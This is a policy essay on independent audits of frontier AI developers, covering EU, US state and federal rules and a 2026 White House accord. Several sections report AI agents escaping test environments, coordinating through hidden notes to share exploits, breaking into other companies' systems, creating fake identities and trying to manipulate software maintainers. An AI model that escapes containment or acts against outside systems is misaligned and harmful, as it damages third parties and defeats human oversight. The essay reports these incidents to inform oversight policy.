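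The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades companies, including some that have given few outsiders access. Its experts may draw on private information, which can make the grades more accurate but also harder to check. Brundage and colleagues consider the index useful for comparing companies but distinguish it from an audit, which uses private information in a structured and explicit way.

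### Could auditors leak secrets?

A company that gives auditors deep access also gives thieves more people to target. Companies already show secrets to accountants, possible buyers and security testers, which is the usual reply to this concern. But a stolen frontier model is a working product, so losing one is worse than losing a set of accounts.

Auditors can reduce the risk of leaking confidential material by working on the company's premises and computers, with each team member seeing only part of the material. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far it has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use. In theory, a company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing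 the data, but these proofs still need too much computing power to be practical for frontier models.

Secrets can also leak from the auditor to the company. If the company sees the auditor's test questions, it can train its next model to answer them well, which makes the test worthless. Auditors therefore also want a secure place to work.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 do not require access to model weights, so the risk of theft is a better argument against rushing into AAL-3 than against auditing in general.

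### Are there enough auditors, and good enough tests?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Apollo Research has 15 to 20 staff. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

Finding qualified auditors should be harder than paying for them. Ten audits at AAL-2 might cost $10 million or somewhat more, which large developers can easily afford. The researchers suggest training academics, who have many of the necessary skills, and combining large audit firms with small specialist groups. They think this would provide enough auditors for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not enough to audit every developer at the highest. If demand grows faster than the supply of good auditors, bad ones will probably do the remaining audits.

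Immature tests are a more serious problem. Models may have seen the questions before, and evaluators use different methods, so the Frontier Model Forum finds their results hard to compare. The worst behaviour a tester finds is also only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, because a better tester might have found something worse. More access does not automatically solve these problems, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* suggests.

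However, much of an audit does not depend on perfect tests. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its own release rules, hid an unfavourable result or sold a different model from the one it tested. In its May review, for example, METR could judge Anthropic's argument inadequate without measuring the risk from automated research. Auditors can also write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so that neither side can adjust them afterwards.

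### False reassurance

An audit can make things worse if it leads people to trust a company more than the evidence justifies. The CDT points to New York City's audits of hiring software, which appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators relied too heavily on the manufacturer's own certification.

They propose that every audit report state its scope, its assurance level and anything the company refused to show. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should assume that it would have counted against the company. Otherwise, a company could get a better result by hiding more.

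Clear reports will help insurers and large customers more than the public, most of whom will see only a headline that the company passed. Expiry dates may help the public more. If an audit's conclusion lapsed whenever the company changed its model or filters, the company could not keep advertising an old result, although it might have to pay for new checks every few weeks.

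## July 2023 to 2026: codes backed by law and audits required by law

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to it. A legal duty removes that choice, so audits required by law can be compared with those that voluntary documents call for. If companies that must have audits get more or better ones than companies that only promised them, a promise is a poor substitute for a law. But even a voluntary document that few companies follow can be useful later if legislators borrow from it.

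Evidence on frontier AI is still limited because the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers will not do so until 2028. There is more to learn from a voluntary European code backed by law, and from New York City, which has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. This should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods, according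 to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is not a complete defence, because its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Under this chapter, a company must test its model for systemic risks and have qualified independent outsiders test it too, normally before the model goes on the market. There are two exceptions.

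The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests (apart from trivial differences), and the company must know of nothing else that would noticeably raise the risk. This is sensible for a cheaper version of an older product, and it won't help a company whose new model is more capable than all its predecessors. But the older model may already have been on sale when the code appeared, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so outsiders may have tested neither model.

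The second exception applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint one. It can then go ahead without outside tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time, so some searches may fail for lack of evaluators, while others may fail because the company offered poor terms. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft of the code, which gave the Commission's AI Office as an example of a possible tester. The final rule on outside evaluators drops that example, which removes an obvious fallback.

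When outsiders do test a model, the code gives them better terms than most evaluators had at the end of 2025. Evaluators should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes 20 business days as enough time for most tests, whereas many earlier test periods lasted only days. Unless the evaluators give permission, the company may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers, so it can't train its next model on the test.

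Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored in 2025 included a promise to let evaluators report their findings without suppression.

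All of this is evaluation. The code's closest equivalent to a compliance audit is a yearly review of whether the company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, but company staff can do it themselves. The code lists third-party auditors only among those who might share responsibility for checking risk management, "if available".

The AI Office receives much of what an auditor would want to read. A signatory must send it the framework and a report on each model, both unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report includes any available findings by outside evaluators and the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or explains why there were none. The public gets a summary at most, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

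### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the other signatories, such as the specialist European firms, are not frontier developers, so the safety chapter may never apply to them. Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

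Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Meta had signed the White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalties, so its refusal suggests that a company reads a promise more carefully when a regulator might enforce it.

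### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

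The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that does not answer gets another request and then risks a fine.

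OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office used its new powers to request more.

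This differs from the Hiroshima reports, which the OECD publishes even when the answers are vague. But a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law, and the company's answers may never become public.

Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act exempts research, which would exclude the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission has little power over the in-house models that Brundage and colleagues particularly wanted auditors to see. Signatories of the code also promised to manage risks during development, but the code is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't extend its scope.

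The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models under its authority on its behalf. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. It can demand whatever access the company's own employees have, and more, including access to source code and model weights. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the experts did.

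In principle, this solves several problems of voluntary evaluation. The company does not choose the evaluators, can't refuse them without risking a fine, and can't study their questions. Finding the experts will be harder, because many of the most experienced evaluators have probably worked with a developer within the past year. The Commission may therefore have to choose between strict independence and relevant experience.

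### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has a longer record of compulsory audits, though of much simpler systems. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

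The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can publish the result and keep using the tool, though someone could still sue the employer for discrimination.

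For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. For example, the tool's score might have to count for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters see the score next to a CV can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be about 9% if half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke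 the law or was exempt.

Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not cover them. In Gujarat, too, especially dirty plants seem to have been less likely to file an audit under the usual rules.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

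A legal duty can therefore fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and hardly anyone checks. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a safety framework though no law required it, a much higher rate of compliance than the students could confirm in New York. The comparison is rough, since the Seoul companies were few, well known and closely watched. But it was public knowledge which companies had promised a framework and by what date, while nobody outside a New York employer could tell whether it needed an audit.

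### Illinois requires yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

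Illinois should have less trouble than New York City with companies exempting themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York State. Those depend on a company's revenue and the computing power it used for training, and outsiders can estimate both quite well for the few companies involved.

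Each developer must publish a framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, its use of third-party evaluations, and the risks of models it uses in-house. For example, if a framework requires a new model to be tested for its ability to help with biological weapons before staff can use it, an auditor could check compliance by comparing the date of the test with the date of first use.

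Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is a fair description of how a developer's conduct is checked, but the developer still writes the framework and sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments.

The law also sets rules for auditors' access and reporting, how long results are kept, and what must be published. Developers must also send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This requirement partly fills a gap that the EU's research exemption may leave.

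MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical to the Illinois law apart from the audits.

| Law | What it requires on outside checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer describes how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how far they were involved for each new model. No audit. | In force since January 2026 |
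| New York, RAISE Act | Similar disclosure. No audit. | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar disclosure and a yearly independent audit of compliance | Law from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The California and New York laws mostly let a developer use no outsiders as long as it discloses that. This resembles the Seoul promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, but under these laws a false statement can lead to a penalty.

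Other states have begun to regulate the auditors. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. California passed one measure to develop standards for them and another to create a public register and ban anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A register would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but slow registration could shrink the already small supply.

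### Bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July 2026 text, is the most detailed federal proposal on outside checks. It has two kinds of check, which depend on a company's revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly independent audit of whether it followed its published framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

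A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment of whether its framework, governance and safeguards are good enough. Only organisations licensed by the Commerce Department could carry out these assessments, and they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The assessments would address the main weakness of compliance audits, which is that a company with a lax framework can pass them.

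However, the standard for acceptable safeguards is vague. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could use this standard to justify a great deal of danger, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company met it.

An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to be strict. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless assessor could keep its licence for years unless someone rechecked its work, as in Gujarat.

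None of this is law, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two rival proposals rely more on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let stronger state laws stand, so the audits in Illinois could go ahead whichever passed.

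### What the laws took from voluntary documents

The safety framework is the clearest example of an idea moving from voluntary promises into law. A few companies wrote the first ones, the Seoul signatories promised to publish them, and the EU code and all three state laws now call for them. Some of the EU code's wording is also close to that of the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. Under the EU code, a framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders affects decisions about a model. The Seoul signatories agreed to continue only if they judged the remaining risks to be below their thresholds, and the EU code's signatories agreed to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

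Similar wording does not prove copying, since many of the same experts and companies contributed to these discussions. But the EU code states that its list of risks takes "international approaches" into account. In the United States, Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary framework as a baseline for binding standards. The lawmakers will have to set the pass marks themselves, because NIST left those to each organisation.

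The duty to have an audit probably came from state legislation, since the White House pledge, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments did not require one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois enacted an audit requirement two years later. The voluntary promise of audits came twelve weeks after that, in the White House accord, whose signatories accepted that its steps might become law.

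## September to December 2026: the White House accord and its deadline for hiring auditors

In the summer before the six companies signed the accord on 29 September, the Trump administration worked on a different kind of outside check, in which government agencies would examine the most capable models before release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test AI models. It made the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. They gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary route. Developers could give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to the models most capable of hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).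 The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, which the administration decided not to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of it, based on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights are not released, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but the person said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would give officials a version close to launch to examine in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own staff might have only limited use of it during the review.

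The company does not choose or pay these reviewers. But outsiders cannot read the criteria, and they cannot assume that a particular model was reviewed, since developers take part voluntarily.

Critics from different sides objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about burdens on companies, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". There is a good reason to hide the test questions from developers, but not to hide which models the framework covers.

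### The summer's break-ins

In the week of the August meeting, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that a model under test had broken into another company's systems.

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, had started with agents that were struggling to finish their security tasks. Nolan describes a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers said that in early May the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up the work. By September, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

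Meta's case matters more for auditing because an outside evaluator made the mistake. While running a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular misconfigured the test environment and accidentally gave the model internet access. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made changes there. Irregular said the misconfiguration was the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

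The distinction is fair, but it is little help to the company whose systems the model changed. Each outside test means a dangerous model can run in one more place, where another team has to contain it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also had trouble, reporting 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It did not fully understand why they had turned to real targets, and began building new network controls and live monitoring.

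A contract with an auditor should therefore specify who contains the model, who monitors it and who pays for any damage. This is not a reason to leave the tests to developers, since OpenAI's agents got out of OpenAI's own environment.

### What the companies signed

The document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is therefore not limited to future AI that is smarter than any human.

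The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the accord's "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company, while it trains and deploys its models | Monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways |
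| Internal team | Company staff with the authority to check the controls | Make sure that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

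The clause about hacking came after three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed such incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices as models improve.

This goes well beyond the 2023 White House commitments, under which outsiders only contributed to the companies' red-teaming. The controls also apply during training, so they should cover unreleased models.

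Trump signed the accord alongside Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk. Most reports from September list Musk as signing for xAI, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) listed him that month as SpaceX's representative, and the White House named SpaceX as the signatory in December. SpaceX owns xAI and Musk runs both, so the two names refer to the same signatory. The name could still matter for the fourth layer, because a committee of SpaceX's board would also have to consider the company's rocket business.

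Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments and both train their own models. They also sell access to signatories' models through their cloud services. If a hospital uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Anthropic's auditor may check the model's safeguards without seeing how Amazon runs the model.

### One finding, from the auditor to the board

Suppose a company has 40 environments for testing models for dangerous skills and doesn't allow any model in them to reach the internet. Engineers block the connections and set up an alarm for any model that gets through. An internal team tests the alarm every month. Then the auditor inspects some of the environments and finds one, run by a contractor, where a model can reach the internet without setting off the alarm.

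The auditor reports this to the board committee as well as to the engineers' managers. Reporting directly to the board is probably the accord's best feature, because a warning that has to go through the executives whose launch it would delay can easily get no further. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball notes.

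The committee tells management to fix the fault, the engineers repair the alarm, and the internal team confirms that it works. A good committee would also ask why the internal team had missed the fault. If the team's list of environments left out those run by contractors, the committee could send the auditor to check the other contractor-run environments. The companies promised that the committee would see that problems get fixed, but they did not promise that the auditor would return to verify the repair.

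The layers of checking offer more protection if they fail for different reasons. If the engineers, the internal team and the auditor each miss one fault in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if they all work from the same list of environments, and a tenth of the faults are in environments that are not on it, the share rises to about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008) because nobody finds those faults. An auditor who builds a new list from network records therefore adds much more protection than one who accepts the company's list.

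### What the accord leaves to each company

The accord is fairly clear that auditors should assess a company's controls, monitoring and detection, but less clear about which risks those should cover. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are only examples, so a company could leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The companies also did not say how often the assessments should happen, so one could be assessed in 2027 and then not again for years.

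The biggest gap is in the criteria. Controls pass if they work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If it intends a filter to stop nine in ten dangerous requests and the filter does, the auditor can report that the control works. The auditor may think that rate is far too low but has no written standard to cite. A company can also choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. The evaluator could test the filter and report a figure without a verdict, which would arguably fulfil the company's promise even though it would not be an audit.

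The accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need or define "independent". The companies also didn't promise auditors any particular access. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher had access to internal systems for weeks. Under the accord, another company could offer its auditor just a slide presentation and two interviews.

The board committee is the only group to which the companies promised the auditor's conclusion. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but it is hard to see how they would if only the board sees the conclusion.

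The accord does not explicitly give the auditor or the committee the power to stop a release. A company could release a model and spend the next two months fixing problems the auditor had already found. The same companies (counting xAI's signature as SpaceX's) had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but the accord has no thresholds.

A company can fill all of these gaps in its contract with the auditor, for instance by agreeing on written criteria in advance and letting the auditor publish a summary. Because the accord leaves so much open, its value will depend on these contracts.

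### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, is the chair, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the trade commission, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor.

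The task force acted before its first official meeting. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), it took its first "action" because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects.

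Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a Bloomberg report that the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

The reporting system could make the audits more useful. If a company reported a break-in that its auditor had failed to anticipate, officials could ask whether the auditor had examined the right things. Nobody outside the company is currently responsible for checking the auditors, and the lack of such checks was a large part of why false reports were so common in Gujarat.

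Putting an intelligence official in charge may limit what the public learns. In August, Representative Lori Trahan had argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Ferguson's agency is civilian and can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company would take a legal risk if it announced an audit it had never commissioned, though probably a smaller one if it hired no auditor and said nothing.

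### Four weeks to hire an auditor

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met representatives of the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The White House published the commitments that evening. The table shows the five that Stan lists and adds what an outsider could check.

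| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
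| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | Whether it met, if the company says so |

The companies also agreed to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

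Fixed dates are an improvement, and a deadline seems to have helped with the Seoul safety frameworks. But anyone could see whether a company had published a framework, whereas the public won't know whether a company has hired an auditor unless somebody announces it. Only one of the five commitments is a promise to announce something.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor who signs in December may not know the criteria. This could help if the auditor points out weak or vague standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps write the standards would later be judging their own work.

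The board committee may also be set up too late to choose the auditor. In American public companies, a committee of independent directors must appoint the financial auditor and set the fee, so that managers do not pick the person who checks them. Under the accord's timetable, managers can hire the AI auditor in December and tell the committee about their choice in January. A company whose board already has a suitable committee could avoid this by letting that committee choose.

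The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and even AAL-1, the lightest kind that Brundage and colleagues propose, can take months. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the committee's first meeting, so most committees will probably review compliance without an auditor's conclusion. The commitment to hold that meeting is also weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, citing Reuters, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

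That report does not name any auditors. METR examined the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, so those four companies could turn to people who already know their systems. The other two, Nvidia and SpaceX, did not take part in that project. Four weeks is a short time to agree on access, confidentiality and the right to publish with a firm that has never seen the company's systems. A company in a hurry may be tempted to sign a narrow contract, or to use a firm that already sells it other services and so has more to lose from a harsh report.

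Common standards could come from the Frontier Model Forum. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that communication between the task force and the companies will now go through the Forum. If its members agreed on, for example, minimum controls for test environments, auditors could apply the same criteria to several companies, although the industry would still be setting those criteria. At the end of 2024, the Forum's members did not include Nvidia or xAI, but they did include Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord.

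The task force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. If its working group asked each company for the auditor's name and contract, the group would have time to see how companies act on a loosely worded promise before it finished its work.

### Self-policing, regulation and lawsuits

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball. The comment is odd because the accord asks each company to bring in an outsider. METR's work suggests that outsiders can examine a frontier developer's systems if they have enough time and access.

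*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, largely treated the accord as the finished job and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and Amodei added that ways to deal with AI's "very real risks" were still being discussed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the text as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws that allows both readings.

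The executives' companies can show that the accord is a start by publishing their standards and their auditors' conclusions in 2027, without waiting for the government. They also have commercial reasons to welcome a light agreement, since it costs less than regulation and may reassure investors. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its stock market listing prospectus, which became public that week.

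The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation, was mostly positive about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a step towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI but says it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and on independent review of their work. Before starting, assessors would disclose their business ties with the developer. They would report which safeguards they examined, which they left out and what they found. These rules would bring work to accredited firms such as Desai's, but they would also close several of the accord's gaps, and the companies could adopt them without a law.

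Desai also writes that when an assessor finds a serious vulnerability, the developer may dispute the finding or try to narrow the scope of the assessment. If the assessor gives in, the board committee never learns how serious the original risk was, however well it handles the repair. The accord has no rule against changing the scope partway through. A simple safeguard would be to send the committee the original scope and every later change.

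Other critics think better audits would not be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said the "only way" to reduce the harm is through strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Pascal is right that the accord does nothing about the race, and a company that delays a launch because of an audit may lose customers to a competitor that does not. But "only" is too strong, given the evidence in favour of ISO 14001 and its voluntary audits, although government inspectors were also watching the audited sites.

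Congress had not agreed on a law by September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that changes in the technology had made an earlier set of House proposals obsolete. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028. Until then, a company that skips the audit it promised faces a greater legal risk from lawsuits than from any audit law.

OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of breaking a law on computer access and fraud, and argue that its agents acting on their own is no excuse. If a court agrees, developers will have a stronger financial reason to find leaky test environments before a model does. If an audit report describes such a leak and the company doesn't fix it, the report could also become evidence against the company. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives companies a reason to act on audit findings, but it may also tempt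 some to hire auditors who will examine less.
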